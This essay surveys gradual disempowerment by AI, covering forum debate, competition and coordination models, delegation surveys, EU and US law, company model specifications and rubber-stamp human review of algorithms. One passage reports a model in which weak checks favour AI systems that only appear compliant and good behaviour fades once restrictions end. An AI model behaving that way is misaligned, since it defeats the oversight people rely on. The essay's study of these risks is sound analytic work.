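*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that culture could become more dangerous once society no longer needs human workers. But it argues that people would still own the companies, so profits would go to human shareholders even if wages disappeared, and governments could tax anything the AIs earned. It sees no reason why the few people running the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had truthful AI advisers. Its guess is that, if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power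 or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

A family with no shares would lose its influence either way. But in this case it would mainly need protection from other people, through rules on ownership and monopolies, and restrictions on AI's autonomy would help less.

One of the paper's authors replied that shares and taxes protect people only while a state enforces them, and that owning something on paper is not the same as controlling it. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the king's name, yet the king has little say over how the government spends it. Another reader pointed out that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they knew the same might happen to them. The example supports fears of a violent takeover at least as well as fears of a gradual one. Ordinary shareholders are a better counterexample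 to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since most have little idea what their companies are doing and still receive dividends.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing control to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Whether it would be good depends on whom the AI is aligned with. The paper's author replied that if a government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, politicians will end up just approving what the systems produce, and that if the systems serve the president personally, the country will become a dictatorship.

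In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader made the optimistic case that people can always ask a personal AI assistant what is about to go wrong and what to do about it. The reader's pessimistic case was that an assistant that follows people's wishes will also respect their wish not to question a cherished belief. Someone could get everything they asked for and still end up miserable or dead.

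Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence because of the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison is much stronger if AI systems have lives that matter morally. The people who gained from the aristocracy's decline could enjoy what they gained, but if power passed to machines that feel nothing, nobody would benefit from having it. Aristocrats' descendants also kept their legal rights, which humans could not take for granted if they lost power to AI.

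### What later work adds

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose power include feedback that makes each problem worse but omit feedback that slows it down, such as protest, political conflict and changes of attitude. The most serious disruption might come from people's reactions before the most powerful AI arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and an AI police force would make resistance harder.

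Some of the change might begin while people still appear to be doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams produce more but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person signs off on it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the change starts with culture, because people govern the economy and the state using values they get from their culture. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but the evidence is much weaker than that claim suggests.

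Delegation can also help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments with games in which a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Groups that delegated to artificial agents succeeded more often, perhaps because choosing an agent in advance commits a player to a strategy. But delegation can also encourage selfishness and cheating, according to the review.

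Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to ask whether AI's dependence on people would make it treat them well. In the model, families of AI systems compete for resources, and helping people uses up some of those resources. If the help just makes society richer, selfish families benefit as much as helpful ones. Helpfulness can survive only if people reward the helpful families in particular, for example by restoring their systems first after a widespread failure. This can work only if people can tell which systems are helpful and the systems still need people to restore them.

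Both conditions can break down in the model. AI systems may learn to restore themselves, and each person is tempted to leave the checking to somebody else, because everyone shares the benefit. If the checks are poor, even strict controls may favour systems that only look compliant. Good behaviour that depended on restrictions can also fade after they end. Real developers choose what to train, so they could steer the process more deliberately than natural selection does in the model, although they also compete with one another.

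### Limits that competition would punish

Kulveit and colleagues discuss rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions or limit AI's autonomy in particular domains. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps without international coordination. Every limit means forgoing some benefit, and the larger that benefit, the harder companies will try to get round the limit. A country that acts alone may also fall behind. If two economies of equal size both grow by 2% a year, and delegating more to AI raises one's growth to 5%, that economy will be about 1.8 times as large as the other after twenty years.

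Good intentions may not be enough. Suppose each of ten countries gains 2 points by letting AI run its economy with little oversight, but each country that does so lowers every country's score by 0.5, including its own. Any country then gains 1.5 by going ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten go ahead, each ends up with 2 − 5 = −3.

If six countries agree to hold back and the other four go ahead, the six get −2 each. That is better than the −3 each would get if all ten went ahead, so even an incomplete agreement helps its members. But the four outsiders get 0, and a member that left would get −0.5. To keep members from leaving, the agreement needs a penalty of more than 1.5 or some benefit that only members receive.

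Collective limits have survived competition before. Britain's Factory Act of 1847 restricted women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours' work a day, and the British textile industry went on growing. A mill owner who had shortened the day alone might have lost business, like Weber's leisurely cloth merchants, but the Act applied to his British competitors too. Few mill workers could vote, but they could stop the mills by striking. If AI replaced most workers, people campaigning for new limits would no longer have that power.

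That is a strong reason to make rules early. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process. It argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It exaggerates the comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is a better guide to the timing, because it was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and it remained one.

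Many limits don't need an international treaty, and some don't need any collective rule. Marta can keep her dinners unoptimised even if everyone else in her class plans every evening with AI, as long as she doesn't mind knowing fewer Spanish words. Irene can decide where to live without asking whether other people delegate that choice. A country can keep human judges by passing its own law, since slower courts would rarely cause it to lose a war or most of its trade. Limits on companies and armies are the hardest to keep, because their rivals can gain customers or territory by dropping their own limits. A company's limit needs a rule that also binds its competitors, and an army's needs an agreement that other countries can verify.

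## 2025 to 2026: where the public, the law and AI companies draw the line

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey of what people would hand over to AI. It covered 289 American adults between April and July 2026. All had used AI before, and 62% felt positive about it, so they probably welcome automation more than Americans in general do.

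### Handing over the work but not the decision

Each person considered nine tasks, one picked at random from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they supposed that an AI system could do all of it and answered the question "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The table gives the answers for three areas.

| Area | None of it | All of it | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) |
|---|---|---|---|
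| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |

Even for emotional support, people gave AI at least a little of the work in about two-thirds of the answers. For personal finance, nearly as many people wanted AI to do everything as wanted it to do nothing, so an app designed for the average customer would suit neither group.

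People who wanted some help from AI then described in their own words how it should work. Wheeler and colleagues conclude from these answers that people often want to delegate the work and keep the authority. One respondent wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The distinction is useful because a system's share of the work can be very different from its share of the decisions. An agent may do 95% of the work of planning a holiday and leave every decision to the traveller. A system that only marks loan files "yes" or "no", after clerks have prepared them, does very little of the work but decides who gets a loan.

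The figures support that conclusion less strongly than the quotations do. Only 8.8% of the usable answers included an explicit request for review, approval or the final say. About 66% included a request for help or suggestions, 48% a request for the AI to carry out the task, and 26% both. Some people may have taken the final say for granted and not mentioned it. The survey shows that some people distinguish between letting AI do the work and giving it authority, but not that most would insist on that distinction.

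It also gives a rough indication of how much people value doing things for themselves, which was Irene's reason for keeping the decision about the care home. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, after the researchers allowed for other differences. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" went with a drop of about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 4, while going from no trust in the AI to complete trust went with a rise of about 1.9. Reluctance therefore seems to have much more to do with whether AI will do the job properly than with fulfilment. But that is an average over all the tasks, including translation and booking trips, which few people do for pleasure. The analysis did not test whether fulfilment matters more in some areas than in others.

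### Work that people would keep human

An earlier survey found even less support for full automation. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks. People chose among doing a task alone, leading with AI's help, helping while AI led, and leaving everything to AI. Most preferred to lead with some help, and no task had an average close to full automation. This was a strict test, because with five responses per task, a task could reach that average only if at least three people chose full automation and nobody chose to work alone. Even travel, the most popular area for automation in 2026, would fall well short of a comparable average, so the two surveys don't show whether people have changed their minds.

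For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center asked a broader sample of about 5,000 adults whether AI should have any role in various matters. Of these, 73% said AI should have no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love. Sixty percent wanted AI to have no role in governing the country, while 27% wanted it to have some. Jury selection divided people more evenly, with 47% against and 33% in favour. About two-thirds accepted at least a small role in developing medicines, and 46% accepted one in mental health support.

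People who oppose using AI for a job might think it would do the job badly, or they might think it shouldn't do the job at all. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate these reasons by surveying 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes. People rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that outperformed human workers at lower cost. They supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. They opposed automating about 12% even in the second case because they found it morally repugnant. For the remaining 30% or so, they neither supported automation nor ruled it out on principle.

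*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists the extremes on a repugnance scale from 1 to 7.

| Occupation | Repugnance |
|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.9 |
| People who look after children | 5.9 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.6 |
| Hearing officers and administrative law judges | 5.6 |
| Athletes | 5.5 |
| Transport planners | 2.4 |
| Filing clerks | 2.2 |

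People probably gave similar scores for different reasons. A faster machine couldn't replace the runners in a 100-metre final, because people don't watch it to learn the quickest way to cover 100 metres. A hearing officer's job is to reach the right decision, so a machine that did so more often would offer something people want. Someone who still objects to it presumably cares about who is responsible for the decision, as Weizenbaum did when he objected to computer judges.

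These are also mostly opinions about other people's jobs. Friis and Riley found that the occupations the public wants to protect from automation tend to pay better and employ a disproportionate share of white and female workers. People would replace some workers, including cashiers, even before the technology is ready. Workers asked about their own tasks usually want a partnership with AI. According to Wheeler and colleagues, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and for nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

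### Whether the preferences will last

Riley himself doubts that the answers are fixed. In SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), he points out that automation is easy to approve of as a thought experiment, and that people may like it less once it starts happening.

People could also come to accept what they now reject. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, those who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task. But people who like handing over a task are also more likely to have tried it, so this doesn't show that using AI changed anyone's mind. Showing that would take a study that followed the same people for several years.

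Americans' use of AI chatbots and their worry about AI have both grown. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that the share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Wider use has not reassured the public as a whole, although a person can worry about AI in general and still find it comforting at a difficult time. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that one adult in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents thought chatbots did lonely users more harm than good, while 19% thought the opposite.

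Views on AI in religion are similarly mixed. The research firm Barna found that many American Christians trust AI to help with their spiritual growth, while large majorities worry that it will misinterpret scripture or undermine the clergy.

Some opponents are less likely to change their minds. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study in which most Americans who opposed AI said they would still oppose it if it proved safe and beneficial. The study also found that headlines about AI moralised the subject more than headlines about vaccines or genetically modified crops did. But people cannot always predict how their opinions will change. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was against God's will. By 1978, when the first IVF baby was born, more than half said they would use it if they could not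 otherwise have a child. Many Europeans, however, still avoid genetically modified food after three decades.

One difference may be that infertile couples gained something they badly wanted, whereas shoppers could hardly tell a modified tomato from an ordinary one. If so, objections to AI therapists may weaken among people who cannot get a human therapist. Objections to AI judges may last longer, because few defendants will learn whether a machine would have treated them better.

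### What the law requires in December 2026

European law already gives people some claim to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The standard example is software refusing an online loan application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the customer explicitly consents, but the customer can then demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the result. National law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police, criminal courts and prisons.

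A bank could get around the word "solely" by having a clerk click "confirm" after the software has decided. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But someone still has to establish how much weight the lender gave the score, which is hard for an applicant who receives a short letter of refusal. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, relaxed its version of Article 22 in a 2025 act. Companies there may now automate more decisions if they tell people and offer human intervention.

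Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. These include systems for hiring workers, marking students, assessing credit and estimating whether a person will reoffend. A person overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. When police use a system to identify someone at a distance, two people must normally confirm the match separately.

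As of December 2026, however, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery, as the National Law Review reports. The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids predicting solely from a person's profile or personality traits that they will commit a crime, though it allows software to support a human assessment based on facts about actual criminal activity. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

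Several American states have restricted the use of AI in therapy. Illinois went furthest among the early ones. Its August 2025 law forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but requires them to disclose that they are not human and restricts the use of people's conversations for advertising.

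The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, so it does not restrict AI in the role that the surveys found Americans least want it to fill. American law has good reasons for keeping the state out of pastoral care, but legislators seem to have been guided more by the existing boundaries of a licensed profession than by public distaste.

The law also applies whether or not the therapy works. In a trial published in 2025, Dartmouth researchers gave Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, to adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Depressed users' self-reported symptoms fell by about 51% on average, much more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot matches a therapist. But a waiting list is the right comparison for someone who can't find or afford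 a therapist. A legislator could answer that most chatbots have had no such trial, which supports requiring one, as McCarthy proposed in 1976, and allowing the products that pass.

### What AI companies tell their systems to respect

Most people who ask AI for advice about their lives use a general chatbot, and none of these laws does much to regulate how it should treat their choices. The companies decide that themselves, and two of them have published the instructions they give their chatbots.

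In January 2026, Anthropic released a constitution for its AI model, Claude. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose essays argue for restraint in the use of power, wrote significant parts of it. The constitution tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Claude should also consider users' long-term well-being and avoid encouraging reliance on itself that they would not endorse on reflection.

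The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". OpenAI's instructions take priority over those of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' instructions take priority over the user's. Within those limits, users can change many of the assistant's defaults. The spec also tells the assistant to support users' relationships with other people instead of encouraging emotional dependence on itself.

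The two documents would probably produce similar answers to most questions, but they rely on different safeguards. The constitution depends more on Claude's judgement of what is good for someone. That judgement could help Irene if she stopped seeing her friends, but it could also lead Claude to nag her about it. The Model Spec says more about who may give which instruction. That makes the assistant easier to predict, but a business, whose instructions outrank the user's, can narrow what the user may ask for.

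Both start from the autonomy of the *user*, and in Irene's case the user is Helen. An assistant that only respected Helen's wishes might help her arrange a move that her mother had never agreed to. The phrase "within their own life and purview" covers this case better than an instruction to respect users, because where Irene lives is within Irene's purview. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep caring about people who are affected by a conversation but aren't giving it instructions. But Claude would know what Irene wants only if Helen mentioned it or Claude asked.

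Users did not vote on either document, and each company can change its own. A model may not follow the published instructions, but publishing them lets outsiders compare the model's behaviour with what the company said it wanted.

### Two proposed lines and a parole hearing

The surveys, laws and company documents identify different things to protect, and none gives a general principle for dividing decisions between people and machines. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier proposes that machines should settle questions of fact once they are better at it, while people keep questions of judgement. If an AI read cancer tests more accurately than a doctor, he writes, "you would take the AI in a second". But he argues that no fact determines the right immigration policy, or whether your right to play music outweighs your neighbour's right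 to quiet. He imagines people working out the rules and machines applying them, with hard cases sent back to people.

Pope Leo XIV draws the line at decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force, which he says must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (English wording from Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He was addressing a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life on 30 October 2026, and the Vatican published the address as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*. He urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because the people they harmed would then have to confront a faceless entity that the humans responsible could hide behind.

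Parole tests both lines because it combines a prediction with a decision about someone's freedom. Suppose Daniel has served eight years of a twelve-year sentence for armed robbery and asks a parole board to release him. The board has to answer several questions.

| Question | Could later events show that the answer was wrong? |
|---|---|
| Will the police arrest him again within three years? | Yes, if the board releases him |
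| Is he sincerely sorry? | Rarely |
| Should an arrest for shoplifting count against release? | No |
| How much risk to the public is acceptable? | No |
| Is eight years enough for what he did? | No |

Schneier's distinction would give the first question to a machine, and some evidence suggests that this could help. Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus studied decisions by New York's parole board between 2012 and 2015. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without an increase in arrests by releasing the prisoners with the lowest predicted risk. As in the bail research, the estimate involves people whom the board did not release, but some of them left prison later, so the researchers could check the predictions against what those people did. The criminologist Richard Berk found that when Pennsylvania's parole board received machine-learning forecasts, it released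 about as many people as before but chose differently, and rearrests appeared to fall.

The second question shows a weakness in the distinction. Whether Daniel is sorry is a matter of fact, but nobody has a reliable record of which past prisoners were truly sorry, so developers can't train or test a machine to judge remorse as they can to predict rearrest. People may be poor at detecting remorse too. The useful test is whether anyone can check the answer, which isn't possible for some questions of fact.

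The remaining questions are for people to answer, but it matters when they answer them. A state could decide once that anyone with less than a 20% risk of rearrest should go free after two-thirds of the sentence, and let software apply the rule. That fits Schneier's suggestion about machines applying rules people have made. But if the software handled 1,000 applications and sent 50 to the board as hard cases, it would also have decided which cases were hard, and nobody would have listened to the other 950 prisoners. The state could let software grant parole but never refuse it, so every prisoner who stayed inside would have had a hearing. A victim's family could fairly object that a mistaken release also harms someone, and that nobody heard from the family before the software granted parole.

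Readers of the essay questioned the distinction from both sides. One thought that society might reject self-driving cars even if they killed fewer people, so facts about accuracy might not settle even a question that looks factual. Another thought that human answers to moral questions depend on the weather, the traffic and whether it is before or after lunch. The lunch example comes from a famous 2011 study in which Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that judges on Israeli parole boards approved about 65% of requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next. Critics soon pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come at the end of a session. Hunger may therefore explain much less of the pattern than many people believe.

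Leo XIV's line puts Daniel's case clearly on the human side because it concerns his freedom, but it is less clear what the board must then do. The Pope says that certain decisions must never be delegated, which suggests that the board itself should decide. But he then demands only oversight, which a board might satisfy by letting software decide and stepping in when something looks wrong. The words "effective" and "informed" rule out a board that never opens the files, but they don't settle how much review, short of a full hearing, would be enough.

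His line also covers decisions that hardly anyone would want a person to make. Some insulin pumps measure a diabetic's blood sugar every few minutes and adjust the dose automatically, and a mistake can kill. Waiting for a nurse to approve each dose would make the pump useless. A defender could sensibly say that doctors and regulators oversee the pump as a whole, by testing it and setting its limits, but one could then ask why a state shouldn't oversee parole in the same way, by auditing the software once a year. The difference is that the pump is designed to do what the patient wants, and the patient can switch it off, while Daniel can't opt out and may not want what the state wants.

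Under both lines, software would estimate the risk in a parole case and a board would decide on release. The lines differ more on the cancer test, where Schneier would trust the better machine and Leo XIV would want a doctor to oversee it. Neither gives much guidance on love, friendship or therapy, where many people feel most strongly.

### When human review is only a signature

Keeping a person in charge works only if that person checks the software's decisions. From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in 0.58% of cases, and some said they lacked the time or feared their supervisors' reaction. It seems unlikely that a short computer-scored questionnaire was right about more than 99%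 of people, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the low rate. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

The time reviewers spend on each case is often a better sign of what they are doing than how often they disagree. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software used simple matching, not AI, and that patients had already received the treatment. At that speed, the reviews took about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. An organisation that automates to save money has a strong reason not to pay for longer reviews.

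Human checks can be just as superficial when lives are at stake. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the report is accurate, the oversight that Leo XIV asks for was missing even though a human approved every strike.

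Wrong AI suggestions can sway experts even when they have enough time and are judging checkable facts in their own field. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

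The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the requirement can make a flawed system look safe and shift blame to the reviewer. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, then show that the planned oversight works before relying on it.

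People can also fail by overriding good advice, as most of the judges in the bail research did, so a rule that only pushed reviewers to disagree more often could do harm. Reviewers need to be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and an agency can measure that ability only if it later learns which recommendations were good.

Some designs do make people pay attention. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, although they liked the system less. A parole board could write down its view of a case before opening the risk score. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine, so that supervisors can see who is still paying attention. A parole board could likewise receive an occasional invented file with an obvious error in its risk score. That would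 show whether members check facts, but not whether they think properly about questions with no right answer, such as whether eight years is enough.
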